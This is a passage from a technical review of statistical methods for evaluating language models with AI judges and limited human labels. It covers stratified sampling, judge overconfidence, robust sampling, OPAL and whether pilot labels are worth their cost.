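Real judges are rarely right about every item they are confident about. The 80/20 example from the section on strata allows for this, because people reject 2% of the items the judge is confident about. Any verdict on the other items is right about half the time, so the judge's agreement rate again equals the model's score, which is 88.4% in this example.

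The next table varies the share of confident items that people reject. It is an illustration that assumes a large pool and an evaluator who knows the error rates and allocates labels perfectly.

| Confident items that people reject | Highest factor with uniform sampling | Factor with ideal allocation | Share of labels on confident items |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 5.8 | 20% |
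| 0.5% | 1.7 | 3.8 | 36% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 44% |
| 2% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 53% |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 71% |

Eight bad answers among the 8,000 confident items in a pool of 10,000 reduce the factor from 9 to 5.8. Rare errors matter this much because the allocation of labels depends on each group's standard deviation, not its error rate. A 1% error rate gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, a fifth of that for a coin flip. Because the confident group is also four times as large as the other, it needs almost half of the labels at that error rate.

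In this example, the factor falls below 2 once people reject more than about 2.8% of the confident items. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 2.8%, an evaluator would have to label about 106 randomly chosen confident items and find no errors, which would use more than half of a 200-label budget.

Caution also reduces the gain when the judge is better than expected. If people reject none of the confident items but the evaluator allocates labels as if they rejected 2%, the factor is 4.2 instead of 9. This is still well above the ceiling for uniform sampling.

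The factor of 9 also depends on collecting no labels from the confident group, which is safe only if the judge is perfect there. For rankings of models, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly proves that human sampling has to continue for the inference to remain reliable, unless the judge is perfect, in which case the sampling rate can fall toward zero.

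### Adaptive sampling has a limit too

*Asymptotic Efficiency Bounds for a Class of Experimental Designs* (Armstrong, 2022) shows that, in large samples, no rule that chooses items from their known characteristics and the outcomes seen so far can beat this ideal allocation. Such rules include stratified designs, pilots and designs that revise their choices after every label.

Armstrong applies the result to a survey in which the researcher knows some characteristics x of everyone in a sample but can interview only a fixed share of them. The best probability of interviewing someone is proportional to σ(x), up to a maximum of 1. No other combination of selection rule and estimator has a lower variance in the limit of a large sample. The proof uses a family of possible populations close to the true one, chosen to make estimation as hard as possible. For that family, no selection rule that stays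 within the budget yields more information than the bound allows.

If x is the judge's report on an item, this survey is the selective labeling problem. The ideal factor in the previous tables is therefore an upper limit as well as a target. *Prediction-Guided Active Experiments* (2024) also derives its sampling rule by minimizing such a variance bound, for experiments in which a predictor is available. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) gives a single bound that covers all sequential designs that do not use future outcomes.

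Armstrong also notes that stratified and independent sampling can both reach the bound, and that stratified sampling can do so with a simpler estimator. This supports using the stratified human mean when the strata are fine enough. But the theorem is about large samples, so it doesn't show how close a design can get to the bound with 200 labels. It also assumes that the pool is a random sample from a much larger population.

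For yes/no labels, a short calculation expresses this limit in terms of the model's score. The standard deviation σ(x) is never above one half, so it is always at least 2σ²(x). For a weak judge, σ²(x) averages at least (1 − θ)/2, which means that σ(x) averages at least 1 − θ. The ideal factor is therefore at most

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{(1-\theta)^2} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

This limit is 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, 3 at 75% and 2 at two thirds. When the model is right less than two thirds of the time, selection based only on a weak judge's reports cannot more than double the value of a label in a large pool. More information can raise the limit. If the evaluator also uses the topic or the length of the answer, x separates the items more finely, and the average of σ(x) stays the same or falls.

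### The test with 57 subjects

Dorner and colleagues recognized that stratified sampling might exceed their ceiling, and tested this on MMLU using its 57 subjects as strata. For each subject, they calculated the largest factor by which a correction could improve on the plain average of the human labels in that subject.

| Judge | Model evaluated | Which is stronger? | Subjects with a factor above 2 |
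|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude | model | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | model | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 | judge | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | judge | 1 of 57 |

The factors varied considerably between subjects, and most were higher than the factor for the whole test without strata. But when the judge was weaker overall, the factor didn't exceed 2 in any subject. Dorner and colleagues conclude that stratified PPI will rarely more than double the value of a label for new models, compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

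That comparison leaves out the gains from forming the strata and from allocating labels unevenly among them. In the 80/20 example, the judge gives every item in a stratum the same score, so its scores have no correlation with the human labels inside either stratum. A correction there has a factor of exactly 1, but the whole design has a factor of 2.3 compared with uniform sampling.

Dorner and colleagues set these gains aside because stratification doesn't require a judge. This makes sense for strata based on school subjects, which an evaluator could form without one. But when the strata come from judge scores, the gain from stratifying is part of what the judge contributes. The MMLU test therefore shows that a weak judge adds little inside subject strata. It doesn't show how much the judge could save by guiding the sampling.

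### Total gains in practice

The replay experiment by Liu and colleagues lets us compare the whole design with uniform sampling. The table shows the MSE without score strata divided by the MSE of the stratified human mean, first with proportional allocation and then with allocation based on judge scores. The preference case is the best of the eight cases.

| Case | Proportional strata | Allocation by judge scores | Same allocation in a much larger pool |
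|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen as judge | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| AttributedQA, system Post-7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| AttributedQA, system RTR-2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The last column, calculated from the reported ratios, removes the effect of labeling a quarter of each pool. Both AttributedQA systems are still far above 2 after this adjustment. The raw ratios exceed 2 for at least nine of the 19 systems when labels are allocated according to the judge scores.

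These results do not show that selective labeling beats the ceiling with a weak judge. On Post-7 and RTR-2, proportional strata alone give a factor well above 2. Proportional strata remove only variance that the judge's score predicts, and a weak judge can predict at most half of the variance, so the judge must have been better on these systems than the theorem's condition allows.

This is plausible because checking whether a passage supports an answer is probably easier than finding the passage and the answer, and the judge, AutoAIS, was trained for this kind of check.

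The judge was weak on other AttributedQA systems, where its scores predicted less than half of the variance. Proportional strata multiplied the value of a human label by 1.9 on RTR-8, 1.7 on RTR-10, 1.8 on RTR-12 and 1.5 on a version of the RTR system that reranks its results. Allocating labels according to the judge's scores instead changed these factors to 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 and 0.98. None exceeded 2, although in theory selection could have raised any of them above that.

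The gains in the eight preference cases ranged from 1.07 to 1.75. They stayed below 2 even though the weak-judge condition is less natural here. A win rate doesn't measure how hard the responses are to judge. If a model wins 55% of its comparisons, a judge that agrees with people on 65% of them is not weak under the theorem.

Some other tests of selective labeling have multiplied the value of a human label by 2 or more, but their predictors may not have been weak. Fisch and colleagues reached a factor of about 2 on the Seahorse summaries with a judge fine-tuned for the task. Zrnic and Candès's survey experiment saved over 85% of the labels for Biden's messaging, which implies a total factor above 6.5. PPI with uniform sampling already had a factor of about 5, so most of the gain came from an accurate predictor, not from selection.

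Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, report that selective labeling nearly tripled the value of a human label on chest X-rays. Instead of making labeling probabilities proportional to uncertainty scores, their method learns a smooth curve that relates the two and minimizes the estimated variance of the final result. At every label budget shown, the method gave a larger effective sample size than standard active sampling, PPI with uniform sampling or human labels alone.

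That test estimated an odds ratio comparing how common an enlarged heart was among patients above and below the age of 40. There were fewer younger patients, so errors in their group affected the ratio more, and the method could gain by labeling more of them. An evaluator estimating a plain average over the whole pool can't gain this way. The test also didn't involve an AI judge grading a stronger model.

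The closest test of a weak helper is a benchmark experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues, which used a smaller model's uncertainty to guide the checking of a larger model's answers. Their largest reduction in MSE was 28%, which makes each human label worth about 1.4 times as much. Their allocation rule stayed close to proportional allocation, so it could not have produced a factor like 9 even with perfect information. However, their more aggressive method, which selected individual questions, did no better than uniform sampling.

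An evaluator with a weak judge should therefore plan for a factor below 2. A higher factor is realistic only if earlier human labels on similar items show that people almost never reject what the judge confidently approves.

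## What goes wrong when the judge is confident and mistaken?

Selective labeling saves the most labeling when people almost never reject what the judge confidently approves. When they do reject some of it, the estimate stays unbiased as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being labeled by a person. But the estimate becomes noisier, because people rarely see the judge's confident mistakes, and each one they do see gets a very large weight.

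### A rare label with a large weight

Suppose a yes/no judge is wrong on 10% of a pool of 10,000 answers, and the evaluator can collect 500 labels, or 5% of the pool. In active statistical inference, an error on an item with labeling probability π adds about 1/π to the variance. (The exact term is 1/π − 1, but the −1 subtracts the same total from every design.) Under uniform sampling, π is 0.05 for every item, so these terms average 0.10/0.05 = 2 over the pool.

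Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of the answers, and the evaluator labels only 0.5% of those. This takes 40 labels and leaves 460 for the 2,000 answers the judge is unsure about, a rate of 23%. If 900 of the judge's 1,000 errors are among the answers it is unsure about, they contribute 0.09/0.23 = 0.39. The other 100 are among the answers it is confident about. They make up only 1% of the pool but contribute 0.01/0.005 = 2, as much as all 1,000 errors did under uniform sampling.

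The total is 2.39, about 20% worse than uniform sampling. An evaluator who assumed the confident answers were correct would have expected the variance to fall by a factor of more than four.

The estimate is noisy because it depends on how many of the judge's hidden errors people happen to label. Suppose these errors are all bad answers that the judge passed. In about 61% of runs, people label none of them, and the estimate is 1 percentage point too high. In about 30% of runs, people label exactly one. That label counts for 200 answers and lowers the estimate by 2 points, to 1 point too low. In the remaining 9%, people label two or more, and the estimate is at least 3 points too low. The errors in the estimate average out to zero over many runs, but an evaluator has only one run. In most runs, the 40 or so labels on answers the judge is confident about all agree with the judge, so the evaluator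 sees no sign of a problem.

### Five labels for a stratum that needed twenty-five

A stratified sample avoids such extreme weights, but confident mistakes can still do harm if the evaluator uses the judge's probabilities to decide how many items to label in each stratum. This explains the worst result in the replay experiment by Liu and colleagues, where allocating labels by judge scores raised the mean squared error by 71.7%.

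Post + rerank, one of the 19 systems in AttributedQA, had 100 answers in its highest-scoring stratum. The judge gave nearly all of them a probability close to 1 of being supported by their evidence, but people accepted only 77%. The standard deviation of the human labels was therefore 0.423, not far from the maximum of 0.5. Because the judge's probabilities implied almost no variation, the rule cut the stratum's share of the 250 labels from 25 to 5.

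With 25 labels, the standard error of the approval rate in the top stratum is about 7 points. With 5 labels it is about 18 points, and the stratum contributes six times as much variance to the final estimate. The other strata gain 20 labels, but these reduce the error by much less than the top stratum adds.

This failure does not affect proportional allocation, because it uses only the order of the scores. Even if the judge overstates the approval rate of its top stratum by more than 20 points, the stratum still gets its 25 labels.

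### Making the judge more or less confident

If overconfidence causes the damage, making the judge's probabilities more extreme should increase the error. Liu and colleagues tested this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94 at T = 0.5 and 0.67 at T = 2.

Changing T has a large effect on the allocation when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose two strata are the same size, and every item has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.99 in the second. With the original probabilities, the first stratum gets about 4 times as many labels as the second. At T = 0.5 it gets 23 times as many, and at T = 2 only 1.6 times as many.

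The researchers changed only the allocation, keeping the strata, human labels and estimator the same. Sharpening the probabilities to T = 0.5 raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 cases, and softening them to T = 2 lowered it in 20. The direction of the effect is clear, although the cases are not independent tests because they share judges and data.

Softening reduced calibration error, the average gap between judge scores and human labels across strata, in 20 cases and moved the allocation closer to proportional in 25. The test cannot separate the two effects, but in one preference case the MSE fell even though calibration got worse, so the change in allocation evidently helped by itself there.

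A badly calibrated judge can still lead to the ideal allocation, because Neyman allocation depends only on how the standard deviations compare across strata. Suppose a judge gives two strata average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, while people approve 60% of the first and 40% of the second. The scores are 30 points off in both, but the judge's probabilities correctly imply that the two strata have equal standard deviations, so the allocation is ideal. Conversely, a judge that gives every item the pool's true approval rate is perfectly calibrated on average but offers no guidance on where to put labels. To justify allocating labels unevenly, an evaluator therefore needs evidence that human labels vary less where the judge is confident, and a good calibration result is not enough.

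### How well do uncertainty scores find the judge's errors?

An evaluator can get an uncertainty score from a judge's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, including the words for each verdict. Only some models expose these, but the evaluator can prompt any chat model for a confidence rating. The evaluator can also run several judges and check whether they agree, or train a second model on past human labels to predict the judge's errors.

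The replay experiment used two of these methods. Its Mistral judge supplied token probabilities, and its Qwen judge stated probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss. On the preference data, allocating labels by Mistral's token probabilities changed the MSE by between −3.0% and +0.3%, while using Qwen's stated probabilities changed it by between −7.1% and +3.9%. Because the judges are different models, these results don't show which way of measuring confidence is better.

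Keeping the judge's full set of probabilities is useful with any method, because the score alone doesn't show how much the human label is expected to vary. A judge that puts all its probability on a tie and one that splits it evenly between a win and a loss both give a score of 0.5, but the first predicts no variation in the human label and the second predicts the maximum.

Stated confidence often works better as a ranking than as a probability. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* used GPT-4o's stated confidence on three text-annotation tasks and labeled items with probability proportional to one minus that confidence. The intervals were often wide because GPT-4o gave high confidence to some wrong answers, which therefore had tiny labeling probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues had used the same kind of scores but avoided part of this problem by learning from human labels how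 large the errors were at each level of confidence.

Agreement among judges fails in a different way. Models with similar training data can make the same mistake, and a unanimous panel then looks reliable when it is wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, designed a risk score for the majority verdict of a panel that tries to catch such cases without human labels. It combines three signals:

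- how close the panel's pooled preference is to an even split;
- how far each judge's token probability is from what the other judges' answers would predict, together with the judge's own uncertainty;
- how much the verdicts tend to change when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the grading instructions, where such tests are available.

They tested the score on five benchmarks. The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong, overall and in the half of the items the score rated safest. The ranking accuracy is the chance that a wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column applies the square-root rule to these error rates, treating the safer and riskier halves as two groups.

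| Benchmark | Judges | Errors overall | Errors in the safer half | Ranking accuracy | Gain over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 8% | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 6% | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 24% | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 16% | 0.63 | 1.01 |

On every benchmark, the new score ranked errors better than four simpler uncertainty scores, but its margin over the best of them was only 0.004 to 0.029. LLMBar and LLMEval² had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are rough.

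Even in the better results, many of the verdicts that appear safe are wrong. When a panel of 17 judges was tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, one in five of the verdicts rated safest was wrong. Dividing the items into smaller groups could raise the gains in the last column somewhat, but large gains require a group with almost no errors, and neither half of any benchmark comes close to that.

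Training a model to predict errors doesn't help much if it has little to learn from. When Liu and colleagues tested robust sampling on AttributedQA, their error model learned from 32 pilot labels and a transformed version of the judge score. The method beat the proportional stratified mean on four of 19 systems. They also tried giving the model the raw score or both versions, and using a simpler model, but the number of systems stayed at four or fell to two.

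### A floor under the labeling probabilities

The simplest protection is a minimum labeling probability that applies however confident the judge is. The equal mix with uniform sampling described earlier keeps each item's probability at or above half the uniform rate and half its original value. The variance is therefore at most about twice what either uniform sampling or the original probabilities would give.

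The next table applies this to the example of 10,000 answers. The ideal rates are the ones an evaluator would choose if they knew how many errors each group contained.

| Design | Confident answers labeled | Unsure answers labeled | Variance from hidden errors | Variance from other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Trusting the judge | 0.5% | 23% | 2.00 | 0.39 | 2.39 |
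| Equal mix of these two | 2.75% | 14% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Ideal rates | 2.5% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The equal mix happens to be very close to the ideal here. It halves the variance of uniform sampling, whereas trusting the judge raises it. If the confident answers contain no errors, the mix increases the variance from 0.39 to 0.64, but this is still far below the 1.80 of uniform sampling.

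A floor can be too low to help. The capped version of active statistical inference that Liu and colleagues tested has a floor of 0.05 on an uncertainty score that can reach 0.5, so an answer the judge scores as practically certain can be a tenth as likely to be labeled as one it scores as a coin flip. On Post + rerank, this method's MSE was 65% higher than that of the proportional stratified mean.

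The same idea works for strata. Averaging the two allocations for Post + rerank would have given the top stratum 15 labels instead of 5. The standard error of its approval rate would then have been about 10 points, compared with 18 under the judge's allocation and 7 under proportional allocation.

### Robust sampling: learning how far to trust the score

An equal mix is a guess about how far to trust the uncertainty score. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* estimates this from data by choosing a point on a path from the uncertainty-based rule (ρ = 0) to uniform sampling (ρ = 1). Every rule on the path uses the same expected number of labels.

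The simplest path is the linear mix, but the paper recommends the geometric path described earlier, which did best of the three tested on survey data. It shrinks the ratios between labeling probabilities. In the example, trusting the judge makes an unsure answer 46 times as likely as a confident one to be labeled. Halfway along the geometric path, the ratio is the square root of 46, or about 6.8. The labeling rates are then 2.3% for confident answers and 15.7% for unsure ones, and the total variance is again 1.00.

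To choose ρ, the evaluator first collects some labels and fits a model of the judge's squared error on each item, êᵢ². The best ρ minimizes the predicted variance, which depends on

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}}.$$

For each of the three paths in the paper, the true variance is a convex function of ρ. It therefore has a single lowest point, and trying a grid of values is enough to find the best ρ.

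This step relies on the error model, which may share the judge's overconfidence. The problem is worst when the evaluator also uses the error model to set the original labeling probabilities. Those probabilities are then already optimal according to the error model's estimates, so the calculation always returns ρ = 0 and offers no protection.

The paper's solution is to assume that the error model may be wrong, and to choose the ρ that does best in the worst case. Each êᵢ² can be off by an amount εᵢ, as long as the square root of the sum of all the εᵢ² is at most c. The worst case puts the largest errors on the items with the smallest labeling probabilities, so the quantity to minimize becomes

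$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_i^2}{\pi_i^{(\rho)}} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\big(\pi_i^{(\rho)}\big)^2}}\,\right].$$

The second term penalizes small labeling probabilities. An item with a 0.5% probability adds 40,000 to the sum under the root, while one at 5% adds 400. When c = 0 the penalty disappears, and as c grows the rule approaches uniform sampling. The paper sets c by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the method on part of the labeled data and tests it on the rest.

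Robust sampling is guaranteed to do no worse than either end of the path, and better than both if the best ρ lies strictly between them, but only in large samples and only if the estimated ρ approaches the best one. The estimate will do so if the error model becomes accurate. With few labels there is no guarantee, and according to the paper, a poor choice of the allowed errors can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

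Even with a good error model, if the judge reports a probability of exactly 0 or 1, uncertainty-based sampling gives the item zero probability of being labeled. That probability stays zero everywhere on the geometric path except at the uniform end, so any error the judge makes on such an item biases the estimate. Liu and colleagues had to account for this bias when they adapted the method. An evaluator should therefore first mix in uniform sampling linearly, which removes the zeros.

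In a small simulation in the paper, the error model estimated errors at half their true size in one region and 25% above their true size elsewhere. With 1,400 labels, uncertainty-based sampling was only as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, a 13% loss. Robust sampling, also with 1,400 labels, was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491, a 6.5% gain.

The tests on real data show the same pattern. In the survey on political messaging, uncertainty-based sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling when the error model had few labels to learn from. Robust sampling avoided this by staying closer to uniform sampling at first and moving away as the error model improved. On the text tasks with GPT-4o's stated confidence, robust sampling sometimes did much better than both uniform and uncertainty-based sampling.

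The replay experiment is a harder test because the pilots were small and other researchers ran it. On the preference data, the robust method's MSE was between 5.5% lower and 0.8% higher than its uniform control's. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena with the Mistral judge, the method and its control had almost identical errors. On AttributedQA, the method did worse than its control on only one system, Post + rerank, by 2.8%.

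The protection therefore worked well in the worst known case of overconfidence. But the guarantee only covers comparisons with uniform sampling and the original rule. On Post + rerank, the robust method's MSE was still 35% higher than that of the proportional stratified mean, which needs no error model.

### OPAL: learning a smooth rule

Robust sampling chooses one number, which sets the position along a path. OPAL, the method that Ma and Candès tested on chest X-rays, learns the whole curve that turns an uncertainty score u into a labeling probability. The curve has the form

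$$\pi(u) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{b}\beta_b\,h_b(u)\Big),$$

where the functions h_b are splines, smooth pieces that join at a few points called knots. The default has five knots. The coefficients β_b minimize the estimated variance of the final result, subject to two limits: the labeling probabilities must add up to no more than the budget, and none can exceed 1. The exponential form makes this a convex problem, so standard software finds the best curve.

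The curve is smooth to limit the effect of noise. If each item's probability were chosen separately, an item whose uncertainty score was far too low would have almost no chance of being labeled. With only a few coefficients, the curve has to suit all the items with similar scores. Ma and Candès do not require the curve to rise with uncertainty, because the best curve may not rise if the scores are poor.

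The experiments compared OPAL with three alternatives: using human labels alone, sampling uniformly with a correction, and sampling in proportion to uncertainty. The last was usually mixed equally with uniform sampling. Each experiment on real data had 500 runs per budget, and the target was always an odds ratio between two groups.

In the case closest to an AI judge, a language model labeled 2,300 news headlines about global warming and stated its confidence in each label. The researchers set aside 200 human labels to learn how the model's errors varied with that confidence. OPAL gave a larger effective sample size than the other methods at labeling budgets of 20% to 50% of the headlines. Even with a fixed rule, it did better than uncertainty-based sampling that updated its rule as labels arrived.

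A second test used tissue images to compare how common one type of breast cancer was among Black and White patients. The classifier was right about 80% of the time but missed many cases in the smaller group. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty was roughly as precise as using the human labels alone, but OPAL was more precise.

A simulation tested how much poor uncertainty scores reduce precision. One group made up 80% of the data, and a simple model trained on 200 examples made the predictions. With about 2,000 labels and the true uncertainties, OPAL was as precise as 3,500 human labels alone. With the model's own uncertainty estimates, it was only as precise as 2,750. In that setting, uniform sampling with a correction and sampling in proportion to uncertainty both did worse than human labels alone.

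The researchers also checked whether more uniform sampling would have helped. Uncertainty-based sampling often needed a large share of uniform sampling, while OPAL usually needed little or none.

These results are weaker evidence about estimating a plain average, where OPAL can't gain by favoring a smaller group as it could with the chest X-rays. Part of the gain may also come from using a baseline that samples in proportion to min(p, 1 − p) without the square root. An evaluator can add the square root without fitting a curve. The experiments did not include robust sampling or the stratified human mean.

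Smoothing also does not remove overconfidence that many items share. In its basic form, OPAL estimates the variance from the classifier's probabilities, as f(1 − f). In the top stratum of Post + rerank, this estimate would be close to zero for nearly every answer, so a smooth curve through those values would again give the stratum few labels. OPAL can correct this only if it estimates the errors from human labels, as in the headline experiment, and if those labels include enough items that the classifier scored confidently.

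For an evaluation with a few hundred labels and no suitable labels from earlier work, an equal mix with uniform sampling is the more practical protection because it requires no error model and its worst case is known in advance. Robust sampling and OPAL are more attractive when the evaluator already has labels that show where the judge goes wrong, or is willing to spend part of the budget on a pilot to find out.

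## Is it worth spending labels on a pilot?

The best allocation gives more labels to the strata where human ratings vary most, and finding those strata requires human labels. An evaluator without suitable labels from earlier work can collect a first batch, called a pilot, and use it to decide how to allocate the rest. The pilot comes out of the same budget, so with a budget of 250 labels, a pilot of 50 leaves 200 to allocate with better information.

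In a two-stage design, people first label the same proportion of every stratum. The evaluator then estimates the standard deviation of the labels in each stratum and uses Neyman's rule to divide the remaining budget among the strata. Mozer and colleagues show that if the final estimate also uses the judge's scores, the evaluator has to estimate how much the judge's errors vary in each stratum, rather than how much the labels vary.

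Methods that give each item its own labeling probability use a burn-in, in which people label every item until they reach a set number. The evaluator then fits the sampling rule and applies it to the remaining items. Fitting the rule requires a model of the judge's errors, like the one in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, and the evaluator can keep updating that model as more labels arrive.

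### Five labels can easily miss a 5% error rate

Suppose the judge confidently passes every answer in a stratum, and people would reject 5% of them. The true standard deviation is 0.22, but no sample of five labels can give an estimate close to that. The chance that the five labels contain no rejection is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The estimate is then zero, and Neyman's rule gives the stratum no more labels. If one of the five labels is a rejection, the estimate is 0.45, about twice the true value.

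| Share of answers people reject | True standard deviation | Chance that 5 labels all agree | Chance that 20 labels all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 77% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 95% | 82% |

Suppose there are two strata of equal size, and people reject 5% of the answers in both. An equal split is ideal. But with five pilot labels in each stratum, 35% of pilots find a rejection in exactly one, and Neyman's rule then assigns all the remaining labels to that stratum. With 100 labels in total, the split becomes 95 to 5. A fixed 95-to-5 split has about five times the variance of a 50-to-50 split.

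Estimating a stratum's standard deviation to within about 25% takes roughly nine labels if people reject 20% of the answers, but nearly 70 if they reject 5%. A small pilot is therefore least able to identify the strata with the largest potential savings, which are those where people almost always agree.

### When an equal split beats a learned one

Economists face the same problem when they use a pilot to decide how many people to assign to treatment and control. The variance of the difference between two group averages has the same form as the variance of a stratified mean with two equal strata, so results for one apply to the other.

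Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, keep the pilot small while the main sample grows without limit. The noise in the pilot therefore never disappears. They compare a Neyman allocation estimated from the pilot with an equal split, and find that the winner depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. The equal split wins whenever the ratio lies in these ranges:

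| Distribution of outcomes | Pilot of 20 | Pilot of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| Strongly skewed (chi-squared with one degree of freedom) | 0.49 to 2.22 | 0.64 to 1.61 |

The ranges narrow slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the pilot size. They widen with kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 15 for the skewed one in the table. For a yes/no label, it is 1 if people approve half the answers, 18 if they reject 5%, and 98 if they reject 1%. So when rejections are rare, an allocation is about as hard to learn as it is with the skewed outcomes, or harder.

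A learned allocation can also lose much more than it gains, because compared with an equal split it can at most halve the variance but can raise it without limit. Cai and Rafi warn that even a large pilot can have this problem if it is divided among many strata. In their simulations, the best of three remedies was pulling the learned allocation toward an equal split.

They also examined ten completed economics experiments and found that the treatment and control groups often had similar variances, so a small pilot would probably not have helped. The variances of strata based on judge scores can differ much more. In the 80/20 illustration, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, a ratio of about 3.6, which is outside all the ranges in the table.

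### How far should a pilot move the allocation?

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, looks for a compromise between ignoring a pilot and trusting it completely. If all the pilot outcomes in one group are the same, Neyman's rule gives that group no observations in the main sample, so its average can't be estimated and the worst-case variance is infinite for any pilot size. But even with only two pilot observations per group, some rule that uses them has a smaller worst-case loss than an equal split.

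Yamin's own rule computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and splits the labels by applying Neyman's formula to the midpoints. For yes/no labels, the standard deviation must lie between 0 and 0.5. If the pilot provides no information, both intervals are 0–0.5, both midpoints are 0.25, and the two groups get equal shares. If the pilot narrows one interval to 0–0.3 and the other to 0.3–0.5, the midpoints are 0.15 and 0.4, and the labels split 27% to 73%. A group where all the pilot labels agree still gets a substantial share, because a few matching labels cannot rule out a fairly large standard deviation.

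Yamin tested the rules in simulations based on four field experiments, defining a rule's loss as how far its variance exceeded that of the ideal allocation. With a pilot of 30, the plain Neyman rule had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, and a loss of 72% in the stratified design. An equal split never lost more than 5.6%. Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an equal split, but it improved on the equal split only slowly as the pilot grew. Even with 500 pilot observations, it achieved only 47% of the available gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the plain rule.

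Yamin suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations from a total budget of n, which is 40 out of 250, 63 out of 500 or 100 out of 1,000. If the remaining labels are assigned by Yamin's rule, worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible. That result is for two groups. With ten strata, a pilot of 40 labels has only four per stratum, which is too few to recognize a 5% rejection rate.

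Yamin also shows that for any pilot plan, there is some population where running no pilot does at least as well. An evaluator therefore needs some reason to expect large differences between strata before running one. Researchers rarely use pilots to set assignment probabilities. Of 10,905 trials registered with the American Economic Association over ten years, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using it for this purpose.

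### Putting pilot labels back into the estimate

If a fifth of the labels go to a pilot and are used only to set the allocation, the new allocation has to cut the variance by 20% to make up for losing them. Including the pilot labels in the final estimate reduces this loss, but they can't simply be averaged with the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do it. Their pilots used a fifth of the budget, or two labels per stratum if that was more. On AttributedQA, this meant 50 of the 250 labels, five in each of ten strata.

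The first method, Completion, uses the known label for each pilot item and estimates the average of the other items in the stratum from the final labels alone. The items labeled in the final stage are a random sample of those other items whatever the pilot results, so the estimate is unbiased. But Completion doesn't use the pilot labels to estimate the unlabeled items. Even when the final allocation was proportional, its MSE was about 19% higher than that of a one-stage sample of the same size.

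Composite also uses the pilot average as an estimate for the whole stratum and combines it with the Completion estimate. The weights are fixed before anyone labels an item, so the combined estimate remains unbiased. With a proportional allocation, it equals the ordinary stratified human mean. But the weights cannot adapt. On AttributedQA, the five pilot labels in a stratum count for 20% of its estimate, whether 5 or 60 more labels follow.

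Pooling averages all the labels in each stratum with equal weight, but it can bias the estimate if the pilot results influence how many more labels the stratum gets.

Suppose that, in the stratum where people reject 5% of answers, the evaluator collects 5 more labels if the five pilot labels show no rejections and 45 more if they show at least one. When the pilot shows no rejections, it supplies half the labels, and the rejection rate in the pooled labels averages 2.5%. When the pilot shows at least one, it overstates the rate, but the 45 new labels dilute the error, and the pooled rate averages 6.7%. Since the first case occurs 77% of the time, the estimated rejection rate averages about 3.5% overall instead of 5%. On AttributedQA, the bias from pooling reached 1.83 percentage points.

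### Did the pilots improve the allocation?

For the learned allocation, Liu and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the judge's errors in each stratum of the pilot. They used its square root in the allocation to keep noisy estimates from moving too many labels. If any stratum showed no variation, they allocated the remaining labels in proportion to the number of unlabeled items. With HelpSteer3 and the Qwen judge, every run had such a stratum, so the pilot never affected the allocation.

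They first compared the learned allocation with a one-stage proportional sample. On AttributedQA, the learned allocation lowered the MSE for 14 of the 19 systems with Pooling, one with Composite and none with Completion. On the eight preference cases, it left the MSE with Pooling unchanged or raised it by up to 60%.

The pilot also has to beat an allocation the evaluator could have chosen without it. The comparison in the next table keeps the same 50 pilot labels but allocates the other 200 using only the judge's scores. Every method uses Pooling, and a ratio below 1 favors the method in its row.

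| Allocation of the last 200 labels | Systems where it beat the score-based allocation | Median MSE ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 1.02–1.72 |
| Average of learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 0.84–1.26 |
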